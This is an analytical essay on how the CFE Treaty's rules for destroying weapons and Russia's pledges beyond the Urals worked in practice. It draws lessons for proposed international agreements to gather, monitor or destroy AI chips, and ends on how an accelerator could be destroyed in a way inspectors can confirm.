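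The approval procedure is an answer to much of this argument, because it let the parties change the rules without renegotiating the treaty or sending it back to their parliaments. They did so about five months after the joint petition and six months before the first interim target. By July 1995 they had adopted seven such decisions. They later went much further for the weapons that the Soviet Union had moved beyond the Urals, accepting that tanks could be left outdoors to decay.

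The pattern of missed deadlines also suggests that the detailed methods were not the main cause. *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty* (Dunay, 2002) lists a state's inability to carry out its reductions as one cause of violations, alongside wars and changes in the military importance of a region. Among the states that had not complied in November 1995, only Belarus was clearly unable to carry out its reductions of weapons in the treaty area. Armenia and Azerbaijan had been at war, and Ukraine and Russia were arguing over a fleet. Ukraine, which was the first to complain about costs, had cut up the last of its surplus tanks in Kyiv a few weeks before the deadline.

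Belarus stopped destroying weapons 21 months after the simpler cuts became available. By then it objected to paying for destruction at all, and no change to the methods could have met that objection. A common fund might have met it if the parties had agreed on one before the reductions began. Creating one midway was harder because paying a state that had stopped would have encouraged others to stop too.

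A looser rule would also have shifted work to the inspectors. If the treaty had required only that a weapon be impossible to restore, each state would have chosen its own method, and inspectors would have had to assess every one. They already had trouble agreeing with their hosts about missing turrets and dismantled tanks. The list of approved cuts meant a team could check a wreck in minutes with a tape measure.

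However, the approval procedure worked under favourable conditions. Any party could have blocked a change, but states from both groups wanted cheaper methods, and nobody expected an army to rebuild a T-55. This shared interest in saving money could also have led the parties to accept methods that were too weak, and the artillery decision of May 1994 suggests that they nearly did.

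## 1990 to 2023: the equipment moved beyond the Urals and the end of the treaty

The CFE Treaty limited weapons only between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before signing it, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, more than all the parties together later had to reduce.

The figure comes from the Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which covers transfers between January 1989 and the signing in November 1990:

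| Class | Moved beyond the Urals | Given to units in the east | Put in storage | Used for replacement and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 | 0 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 | 0 |
| Artillery | 25,000 | 1,600 | 16,400 | 7,000 |
| All three | 57,300 | 20,800 | 29,500 | 7,000 |

One chapter of the US inspection agency's history puts the equipment moved beyond the Urals at "more than 57,000" pieces. Another chapter, *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* (Federation of American Scientists), gives "more than 50,000" and dates the transfers to the final months of the talks. The Soviet figures are more precise and cover almost two years.

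Soviet holdings in all three classes exceeded the Soviet ceilings at signature, so each of these weapons would have added one to the Soviet reduction liability if it had stayed. That liability would have been 23,975 tanks instead of 7,575, and 25,763 artillery pieces instead of 763. This assumes that the negotiators would have agreed on the same ceilings and that the Soviet army would not have scrapped any of the weapons first. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* makes the more cautious claim that Moscow would have had to destroy most of the moved weapons.

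### Why the move was legal

No state had signed the treaty yet, so none had a duty to keep its weapons in place. The treaty calculated reduction liabilities from each state's holdings at signature, so it did not count weapons already moved beyond the Urals.

NATO governments accepted that the transfers broke no commitment but thought they violated the spirit of the talks. They also worried that the weapons could quickly be brought back. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* urged the United States not to sign unless the Soviet Union agreed separately to destroy the equipment. The United States signed anyway, but it and many other parties then delayed ratification, which gave them another chance to bargain.

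A chip agreement that counted holdings as of the day of signature would give owners the same incentive to ship chips to a country outside the agreement during the talks. Counting holdings as of a date before the talks began would remove much of that incentive, but only if reliable records existed for that date.

### What the Soviet army wanted the weapons for

Soviet officials gave their Western counterparts several innocent explanations. Wilcox (2020) quotes many of them in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a dissertation that draws on Soviet archives. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze wrote to US Secretary of State James Baker in October 1990 that the transfers followed from the cuts Mikhail Gorbachev had announced in December 1988 and from a new defensive doctrine. Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev, an adviser to Gorbachev, said that the army was leaving Eastern Europe so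 fast that it had nowhere in the European Soviet Union to put everything.

Senior officials gave another reason in a report they sent to Gorbachev on 17 December 1990. Because the Warsaw Pact was falling apart, they expected NATO to outnumber Soviet forces by 1.4 to 1 once both sides reached their ceilings. To compensate, they wanted "a certain reserve quantity of combat equipment in a mobilization reserve" beyond the Urals. Within two months, almost the same group of officials approved instructions for the new foreign minister, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, to assure Baker that the Soviet Union did not intend to create a strategic reserve there.

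Wilcox concludes that the Soviet leadership misled the West and that the General Staff had earlier deceived Shevardnadze. The two documents strongly support the first conclusion. They are weaker evidence of why the transfers began, because the officials wrote to Gorbachev a month after the signing, when nearly two years of transfers had already ended. The army may have moved the weapons partly because it lacked space, and only later judged how useful they would be as a reserve.

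The transfers also spared the army the cost of destroying the weapons by the treaty's methods and, as Wilcox points out, kept the weapons away from foreign inspectors.

### Equipment reassigned to naval forces

The Soviet Union also tried to exempt some equipment that remained in the treaty area. According to the inspection agency's history, Soviet data at signature listed 6,289 items as assigned to naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover these forces.

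NATO replied that the ceilings applied to every tank in the area, whichever service operated it. If a state could have avoided the ceilings by putting a tank division under naval command, they would have limited very little. The Soviet side answered that the changes were genuine, and one general said that three divisions had been moving to coastal defence since 1987.

Shevardnadze himself apparently learned of the claim only in December 1990, at a meeting with Baker in Houston. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, recalled that Shevardnadze left a Soviet general to explain it and sat "stone faced". Shevardnadze resigned within weeks.

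In March 1991, Defence Minister Dmitriy Yazov advised Gorbachev not to give in to the American position. By his count, it would add 3,439 weapons to the 19,700 that the Soviet Union already had to destroy. He also feared it would lead to limits on land-based naval aircraft while the US Navy remained unrestricted. The two sides settled the dispute only after Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush intervened.

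### The two pledges of 14 June 1991

Two Soviet statements, issued in Vienna on 14 June 1991, settled the dispute. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) dealt with the reassigned equipment. Its last paragraph made the statement legally binding for as long as the treaty lasted.

Under this statement, the naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to count them within its national ceilings. It also had to make extra reductions of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, equal to what those forces had held at signature. For 753 of the armoured vehicles, all MT-LBs, it only had to make the small modification that already exempted thousands of others. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits.

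The Soviet Union therefore gained little in numbers from the reassignment. However, it had to destroy or convert only half of the extra items inside the area, under inspection. It could withdraw the other half, nearly 1,500 items, and destroy an equal number beyond the Urals without inspectors.

The statement to the Joint Consultative Group covered the equipment that had already crossed the Urals. The Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there between 1991 and 1995. Those 14,500 weapons equalled about a quarter of the number it had moved.

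The inspection agency's history calls this pledge politically binding in *Reduction Years* but a "legal declaration" in its chapter on the Urals commitments. Wilcox also calls it politically binding, and the texts support that reading, since only the naval statement has a clause making it legally binding. Dunay, writing about later promises made alongside the treaty, explains that breaking a political commitment does not breach international law, though it may still give other states good reason to worry.

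The pledge let Moscow choose which weapons to destroy "from among" its treaty-limited equipment beyond the Urals, which included weapons that had never been in Europe. The army could scrap an old tank that had spent decades in Siberia and keep a better one that had arrived in 1990.

The pledge also fell short of what Shevardnadze had told Baker eight months earlier. He had written that the army would give modern tanks to its eastern units and destroy or convert the rest. According to the June figures, the rest came to 8,400 tanks, which the army now planned to use to replace worn-out equipment.

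In return, the Soviet Union assured the other parties that it would tell them where the stored weapons were and how many each site held as of 1 July 1991. It would also store tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery separately instead of in complete sets for military units. A tank depot would then have had no guns or personnel carriers, so the army would have needed longer to form a division and send it west.

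This pledge gave the other parties no right to inspect reductions. The Soviet Union promised to give advance notice of places and numbers, and to use methods that left "sufficient visible evidence" of destruction. According to *Reduction Years*, NATO could monitor the reductions only by satellite. A satellite could show rows of tanks with their turrets removed, but it could hardly show whether anyone had cut a breech ring or severed a gun pivot, and it could not show serial numbers.

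### A third of the work by the end of 1995

After the Soviet Union broke up, the pledge applied to equipment in several countries. The defence ministers of Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan agreed on their shares only in September 1993, more than halfway through the period. Russian officials reported slow progress at each stage:

| Date of report | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total | Share of pledge |
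|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | 446 | 439 | 219 | 1,104 | 8% |
| Late 1995 | 1,141 | 608 | 2,709 | 4,458 | 31% |
| January 1996 | 1,264 | 685 | 3,453 | 5,402 | 37% |
| Pledge | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 | 100% |

The figures for 1993 and 1996 come from Wilcox, and those for late 1995 come from the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow to Violate Another Arms Control Deadline*. The 1993 figures cover all obligations outside the treaty, so they may include some of the naval reductions. Tanks were furthest behind, with only 21 percent done by January 1996, compared with 49 percent of the artillery.

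The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained to Congress in January 1995 about "the pace and validation" of the work. About six weeks before the deadline, Colonel General Dmitriy Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not afford to finish on time and asked for an extension to the end of 1998. He said the weapons were no threat because bad weather and a lack of maintenance had made them useless.

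Officials and outside observers agreed that money for destroying the equipment was short, but the cost estimates conflict. In November 1993 a Russian general put the cost of destroying one tank at 800,000 roubles, which Wilcox calculates was roughly 0.01 percent of the country's annual defence budget. At that rate, destroying 6,000 tanks would have taken more than half of a year's defence spending. That looks far too high, because Wallner reports that Russia put its costs beyond the Urals at about 30 million marks, less than a third of the estimate for Germany's reductions. Either the budget figure or the cost per tank is probably wrong.

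Kharchenko also blamed a lack of destruction facilities in the region and the poverty of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, where much of the equipment had ended up. But when Western experts suggested filling the tanks with concrete, a cheap method, Russia refused because it wanted to sell or reuse the scrap metal.

Inside the treaty area, by Wilcox's figures, Russia had a liability of about 14,000 weapons, almost the same as its pledge for the equipment beyond the Urals, and met it by the deadline apart from the dispute over the Black Sea Fleet. Those reductions were legally binding and inspected, while the ones beyond the Urals were neither legally binding nor open to inspection. About a third of the reductions beyond the Urals took place on time.

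Russia also had more destruction sites in the west and did not control all the territory covered by the pledge, so law and inspection may not have made the difference. But a government that can afford only part of the work it promised is likely to start with the part that other states can hold it to account for.

### Hatches open: the 1996 terms

The parties did not agree to Kharchenko's extension when he asked for it, but settled the matter at their first Review Conference in May 1996. An annex to the CFE Treaty States Parties' *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996) contains the Russian terms, including a new target date of 2000 and five ways for a weapon to count as destroyed or militarily unusable.

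Russia could still destroy or convert weapons in a way that left visible evidence, or submit documents for weapons it had already destroyed. It planned to submit documents for weapons destroyed inside the treaty area after 17 November 1995, so destroying a tank in European Russia could count toward a pledge about tanks in Asia.

A third option let Russia leave tanks and armoured vehicles out in the weather. Russia had to park them separately, with their hatches and engine covers open. Before removing them for scrapping, it had to notify the other parties of the removal and invite foreign experts to examine a representative random sample at the experts' own expense. Wallner describes this as accepting simple decay as a method of reduction.

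The method was very cheap, but rain and frost ruin engines, wiring and sights long before they do much damage to the hull, turret and gun, which the original procedures had targeted. A tank left open for several winters would need an expensive overhaul, but its owner would still have its essential parts.

The scrapping that was supposed to follow was therefore important. The text does not say clearly whether a tank counted once it stood in the yard with its hatches open or only when Russia reported that it was leaving for scrap. The first reading would have given Russia credit for tanks that a determined owner could still repair. Expert visits offered some protection, but they required a Russian invitation and covered only a sample.

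Russia could also invite experts to count weapons that were already derelict. Finally, it could count weapons it transferred to other treaty parties inside the area, as long as both states notified the transfer. It makes little sense to call a working tank militarily unusable because it had gone to a neighbour, but the tank would then count against the neighbour's ceiling and so at least be back within the treaty's limits.

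If Russia could not eliminate all 6,000 tanks by 2000, it could eliminate extra armoured vehicles in place of up to 2,300 of them. It could then meet the overall total by eliminating 3,700 tanks, 3,800 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces. Wallner calls this substitution new, and not just for the CFE Treaty. It was a large concession if one armoured personnel carrier could count in place of one tank. Russia still had to eliminate the remaining tanks later, at a date that depended on their service life and the money available.

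The conference settled the diplomatic dispute over the equipment east of the Urals, and the British minister David Davis told Parliament that it had "resolved" the problem (Hansard, 1996). But Russia still had about nine thousand weapons to eliminate, judging by its January figures.

### Whether Russia finished

Russia fulfilled the pledge on tanks about seven and a half years later than the Soviet Union had promised. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia announced on 7 June that it had finished, and the United States and its NATO allies confirmed this. The association's report describes the pledge as a dozen years old, which puts the announcement in 2003.

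The confirmation is good evidence, because the NATO states had complained about the transfers for years and had satellites to check the Russian account. But the association does not say how many tanks workers cut up and how many they left in the open until they rusted, and it does not give separate final figures for armoured vehicles and artillery.

The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) offers some indirect support. It lists eleven compliance issues for Russia, and the pledge on equipment beyond the Urals is not among them. That omission alone would prove little, since the report is mainly about legal obligations. But it also covers the naval reductions that Russia and Ukraine had inherited together, and it describes only Ukraine's part as unfulfilled.

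### 2007 to 2023: suspension and withdrawal

When Russia announced the end of its tank reductions, the treaty was already in trouble. Russia had long objected to the flank limits, which restricted its forces near its northern and southern borders, and it exceeded them during its wars in Chechnya. The parties relaxed these limits in 1996. At a summit in 1999, they signed an adapted treaty with higher flank limits for Russia, and Boris Yeltsin promised to withdraw Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia never fully withdrew them, and the NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until it did.

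President Vladimir Putin announced a moratorium on the treaty in April 2007. According to *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* (Felgenhauer, 2015), the moratorium turned out to have no legal basis, so in July Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation instead. The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007.

Russia then stopped sending data and refused every inspection, turning down 90 requests from the United States and its allies by the end of November 2010. The US government argued that the treaty did not provide for suspension and that Russia's complaints did not justify it under customary international law either. The NATO members continued to meet their own obligations but warned that they would not do so indefinitely.

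Russia did not need all the weapons the treaty allowed it, so the limits were not keeping its army smaller than it wanted when it suspended the treaty. Felgenhauer suspects that Russia's main aim was to end the inspections. General Yuri Baluyevsky, then chief of the General Staff, had complained to the Russian parliament that the treaty let the United States constantly monitor Russian troops. Russia invaded Georgia less than nine months after the inspections stopped. This timing fits Felgenhauer's theory but does not show that Russia was already planning the invasion when it suspended the treaty.

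Wilcox gives more weight to Russia's wish to dominate its neighbours, increasingly by stationing and using troops there. Russian officials mostly blamed NATO's expansion and its members' failure to ratify the adapted treaty. On any of these accounts, the treaty failed because of disputes over where armies could be and who could monitor them, and the duty to destroy surplus weapons played little part.

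Suspension also did little to undo the reductions that states had already made, since tanks cut up under the 1990 rules remained destroyed. But the treaty had let states disarm some trainer aircraft and helicopters instead of destroying them. Russia could have refitted weapons to these, and inspectors could not have checked after December 2007, though Russia is not known to have done so.

Russia kept attending the Joint Consultative Group for more than seven years after the suspension. It left in March 2015 and asked Belarus to represent it there. Euronews (2015) reported that Moscow was "completely" ending its actions under the treaty, although it legally remained a party.

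Russia completed its formal withdrawal from the treaty at midnight Moscow time on 7 November 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023). The Russian foreign ministry said the treaty was now "history", as European Pravda's *Russia Completely Withdraws from Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023) reported. The online overview *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* dates the withdrawal to 10 May. A party had to give 150 days' notice, so notice for a 7 November withdrawal was due by 10 June, and the May date probably marks an earlier step within Russia.

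The treaty's NATO members responded on 7 December 2023 by suspending their own participation. They did not withdraw, so the treaty still existed but had lost most of its practical effect.

### Whether the stored tanks came back

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, journalists and military analysts have reported that Russia is refurbishing Soviet-era tanks from storage. Some of the weapons moved beyond the Urals may therefore have returned to Europe, as NATO had feared in 1990. But these reports do not show where the tanks were in 1989, or whether Russia had ever counted them as destroyed.

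Russia could lawfully keep many tanks under the pledge. The Soviet Union had moved 16,400 east of the Urals and promised to eliminate 6,000, so at least 10,400 of the transferred tanks could remain, and more if Russia scrapped tanks that were already in Asia. Russia also had tanks that had always been east of the Urals, and others could have arrived from the west after the signing. Refurbishing any of these would not mean that Russia had faked its reductions.

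It would be far more serious if Russia had repaired tanks that it had already counted toward the 6,000. This is conceivable for any tanks that it left in the open under the weathering option and never scrapped. Proving it would require matching a refurbished tank's serial number to a record of the Russian reductions. Such a record may not exist, because the 1996 terms did not require Russia to record serial numbers.

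A link to the transfers as a whole would be easier to investigate. In 1991 the Soviet Union promised to tell the other parties where the weapons were stored and how many there were. If it or Russia did so, researchers could compare that information with satellite images of the depots Russia has emptied since 2022. The comparison would show which of those depots had held equipment from Europe, but not which individual tanks came from there.

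## 2023 to 2026: proposals to limit, gather or destroy AI chips

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements that cover AI chips. Most would count the chips, control who can buy them or restrict what owners do with them. The most detailed draft also has rules for destroying chips, but it would let countries keep all the chips they already own.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning any AI system whose development takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Governments would have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, and accept checks on how owners used it. Inspectors would have an inventory much like the CFE Treaty's, but owners would not have to give up any chips, because the cap would not limit how many chips a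 company could own.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to countries that had not met international safeguards. The agreement would apply to future sales, so a country refused new chips could still use its old ones, but it would soon fall behind because chips become outdated quickly.

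*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a third idea, a registry in which owners or data centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they had and where. The record would be updated after each sale. If governments set up the registry before negotiations began, it could provide the records needed to count holdings as of an earlier date.

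### Gathering chips into monitored facilities

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 goes furthest. MIRI argues that AI much smarter than people, built with present methods, would most likely cause a catastrophe. The agreement would halt development of such AI for as long as necessary, possibly decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and gather chips where inspectors could check that they weren't being used for such runs.

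Each member would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days after the agreement took effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the training limit. Large data centres could stay where they are but would be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, but would keep ownership of the chips.

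Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work on the same task. Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. A cluster is also covered if it has more memory than 16 H100s, even if its processors are slow.

Each member would submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, a member would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

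The draft also forbids members to split up, hide or reassign chips to avoid these duties. A similar rule in the CFE Treaty would have helped against the Soviet attempt to exempt tanks by assigning them to naval infantry. But the rule takes effect only with the agreement, so it would not prevent earlier moves like the Soviet transfers beyond the Urals. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking large clusters before then, which would at least make such moves easier to notice.

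MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, names START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons, as the inspiration for the chip article's rules on consolidation, inspection and information sharing. The full report also cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the destruction of chemical weapons plants, among other precedents, but does not mention the CFE Treaty.

### The rules for destroying a chip

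One paragraph of the chip article would treat a "broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned" chip as a working one until the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspection agency, had coordinated the certification of its destruction. Members could not destroy chips without oversight. "Surplus" seems to mean chips that an owner no longer wants, since the draft sets no ceiling that a country could exceed.

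This differs from the CFE rules in several ways:

| Question | CFE Treaty | Draft of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much may a country keep? | Up to a national ceiling for each class | No limit on total chips, though limits on annual production are possible |
| Does a broken item still count? | Yes, until the state reduced it by an approved procedure | Yes, until the agency certified its destruction |
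| Which methods of destruction are valid? | Those in the protocol, plus later additions | Those the agency approves, in an annex still to be written |
| May the owner reuse parts? | Yes, unless the protocol marked them for destruction | No, unless the agency expressly authorises it |
| Who can block a new method? | Any party | The United States or China |

The ban on reusing parts is much stricter than the CFE rule. Scher and colleagues do not explain the ban, but elsewhere they worry that someone might repair broken chips and use them in an unmonitored facility. The ban is probably meant to prevent this, since a failed accelerator may still contain a working processor or working memory.

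The missing annex is a larger gap. The chip draft names no method of destruction, whereas the CFE negotiators specified where to cut a gun tube to within 100 millimetres. This omission is understandable in an illustrative text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law. But a government could not judge from the draft what destroying a chip would cost, or whether an inspector could confirm that it had been destroyed.

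### When a country would have to give up its chips

The draft sets no ceiling, but the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could order a member that broke the rules to give up hardware. The council decides by consensus, so it could not order either country to do this without that country's agreement.

A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it would have to send its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. The CFE Treaty had no such requirement, and Russia left in 2023 with its remaining tanks. The new rule is sensible in principle but would be hard to enforce, because a country that left in order to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation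 Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

One of their suggestions is for the United States and China to install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. The two countries would then prepare for the clusters' destruction while they were still cooperating. But each would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated dispute, and trust that no hacker could use them.

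If a member breaks the rules and other pressure fails, the draft would let other members seize or destroy its chips by force. The same applies to countries outside the agreement. Members using force would have to stop once inspectors had verified that the country had surrendered or destroyed the chips.

The draft also requires owners to switch off their chips if the agency cannot be confident that the chips are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved methods must then continually confirm that the chips stay off. Like a tank in storage, a switched-off chip could return to use, so the monitoring would have to last as long as the chips remained useful. By contrast, CFE inspectors needed no further checks on a tank once they had confirmed it was scrap.

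### The case for gathering over destroying

Scher and colleagues call gathering chips "the only feasible option short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles" because, they argue, inspectors cannot reliably control today's chips from a distance. For instance, an owner could refuse a software update that reports a chip's location, and a capable government could probably defeat the chip's security features. They think reliable built-in controls are two to five years away.

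They prefer gathering chips to destroying them because people could go on using existing AI services. Countries would also have a reason to join, because members could keep their chips and would refuse to sell any to outsiders. An agreement that began by destroying every member's data centres would be much harder to accept.

The main argument for destruction is that a government could misuse gathered chips very quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the 10^24 limit in under three hours. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would need, but even a run 100 times larger would take the same chips only about 12 days. If countries dismantled both their chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other governments far longer to respond.

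They accept that their compromise may not strike the best balance. It relies on inspectors to notice a violation and on governments to act at once. Gathering the chips would at least make it easier to act, because they would be in known places. The November report says gathered chips would be easier to "disable", while the version in the notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says "destroy".

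The choice between gathering and destroying chips also depends on what AI models can do without further training. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem enough to advance superintelligence substantially. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on detecting training. If models become able to do important AI research, chips that only run them become dangerous too, and inspectors would have to judge what each model was working on, which Scher and colleagues say might become impossible. Their rules would then require owners to switch the chips off, and gathering would lose most of its advantage over destruction. Models have improved considerably since August 2025, so the judgment that running them is not enough needs checking again.

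### Hidden chips

Inspectors must find chips before they can be gathered or destroyed. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Their proposal would rely mostly on informants and black-market monitoring to find small sites. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need about four months to reach the 10^24 limit.

That time may shorten as algorithms improve. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five after one year and two after the next. The paper proposes restricting research into better algorithms partly for this reason. The CFE negotiators had no comparable problem, because a stored tank did not become more powerful each year.

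The draft's inspections of suspicious sites also have a serious weakness, because the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on its own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and its ability to penalize the refusal.

The risk that a country hides chips is arguably a stronger objection to destroying them than to gathering them. If every other country had destroyed its chips, a country that secretly kept 100,000 would have a lead that nobody could quickly close, whereas countries that had only gathered their chips could start using them again.

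Countries that never join are a related problem. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without them, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect AI efforts elsewhere. This argument is more convincing for countries just starting to acquire chips than for a country that already has a large stock.

### Buying chips out or dismantling the industry

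Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from willing owners and put them in monitored facilities, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips there voluntarily. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price to certify their destruction. The US government could force a sale, because the Fifth Amendment allows it to take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation.

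Compensation could be very expensive. Buying 2 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100 would cost about $62 billion. Used chips would cost less, and an agreement restricting their use would lower the price further. But the CFE parties never agreed on a common fund even for their own reductions, which would have cost about $420 million in total at Belarus's rate.

Some campaigners would go further and dismantle the AI chip industry along with its products. They argue this is practical because the main suppliers are in the United States and a few allied countries. They also say consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. But many firms and individuals now pay for AI, so losing it would matter considerably. Scher and colleagues discuss destroying existing chips as an alternative to their plan, but do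 not think the extra safety clearly justifies the loss.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Recent US policy has mostly been about selling chips. In December 2025, President Donald Trump decided to approve export licences for certain advanced chips. *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, defended the decision, arguing that AI progress had plateaued and that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the largest chip market. Progress since then has undermined the first argument, but the second remains a strong commercial reason to oppose any limit on chips.

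The proposed US Chip Security Act concerns verifying the location of exported chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that verification would let American companies export more. Location records could later help an international inspectorate, but supporters are not presenting the bill as a step toward removing chips.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Washington expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep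 humans in control of the technology. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November.

Bessent's list does not cover how many chips a country may hold or what should happen to those it already has. No known official text from either government proposes removing existing chips. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

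The incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's suggested path to an agreement, in which officials set up secure communications and then share information about their most important AI systems and hardware. The two governments would next have to negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to verify them. MIRI expects the full agreement, including the duty to gather chips, only after that.

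## How could a chip be destroyed so that an inspector can tell?

Scher and colleagues left their annex on destruction methods unwritten, and other proposals also omit these methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches, but no category covers procedures for destroying chips.

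The CFE Treaty required visible damage to a few hard-to-replace parts, and the same approach could work for AI accelerators. There are no known official rules for destroying accelerators, so the evidence has to come from chip repair, data destruction and the scrapping of military equipment.

### The parts of an accelerator

The H100's logic die is the thin piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. It covers 814 square millimetres, about the area of a large postage stamp, and holds 80 billion transistors, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. The server version of the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory totalling 80 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. A thin connecting layer, the interposer, joins the die to the memory. The die, memory and interposer together form the package.

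Solder holds the package to a circuit board, which also carries the parts that regulate the package's power. Nvidia sells the assembled board as a server module or a plug-in card. TechInsights' *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* puts the card's performance about one-third below the module's. Nvidia's DGX H100 server combines eight H100s with ordinary host processors, main memory, storage drives, network cards and power supplies.

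These parts differ greatly in how easily an owner could replace them:

| Part | Where a replacement would come from | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced logic chips | Destroy |
| Memory stacks | Three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Destroy |
| Interposer and packaging | Mostly TSMC | Destroy along with the die |
| Module board | Many circuit-board makers | Keep for inspection, then recycle |
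| Rest of the server | The ordinary computer market | Let the owner keep it |

The facts about suppliers come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Ranking the parts by manufacturing cost would give a different order. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the memory in a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, costs $2,900 and the packaging $1,100, while the logic die accounts for less than 15 percent of the total. But an owner who lost only the die could hardly buy another, because so few factories can make it.

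### What repair workshops can save

Chinese factories already move processors and memory from one board to another on an industrial scale. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a production line in Shenzhen that turns Nvidia gaming cards into cards for AI servers. Workers test each card, then lift off the processor and memory with special soldering equipment. They clean these parts, mount them on a new board, and test the rebuilt card for 24 hours.

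The new boards are cheap. According to Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*, a kit for the older RTX 4090 costs about $142 and includes a board with room for twice the original memory. One technician filled the extra places with memory from defective cards. If a treaty gave credit for smashed boards, an owner could remove the valuable parts first and later solder them to new boards, much as an army could fit a spare tube to a surviving breech.

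Gaming cards are easier to take apart than an H100, because their memory chips sit separately on the board. An H100's memory is inside the package, so a workshop would normally have to move the whole package. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* reports that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repair advanced Nvidia chips, and judges that they can probably resolder a package. One firm handles up to 500 chips a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that the firm also has a room that can hold 256 servers.

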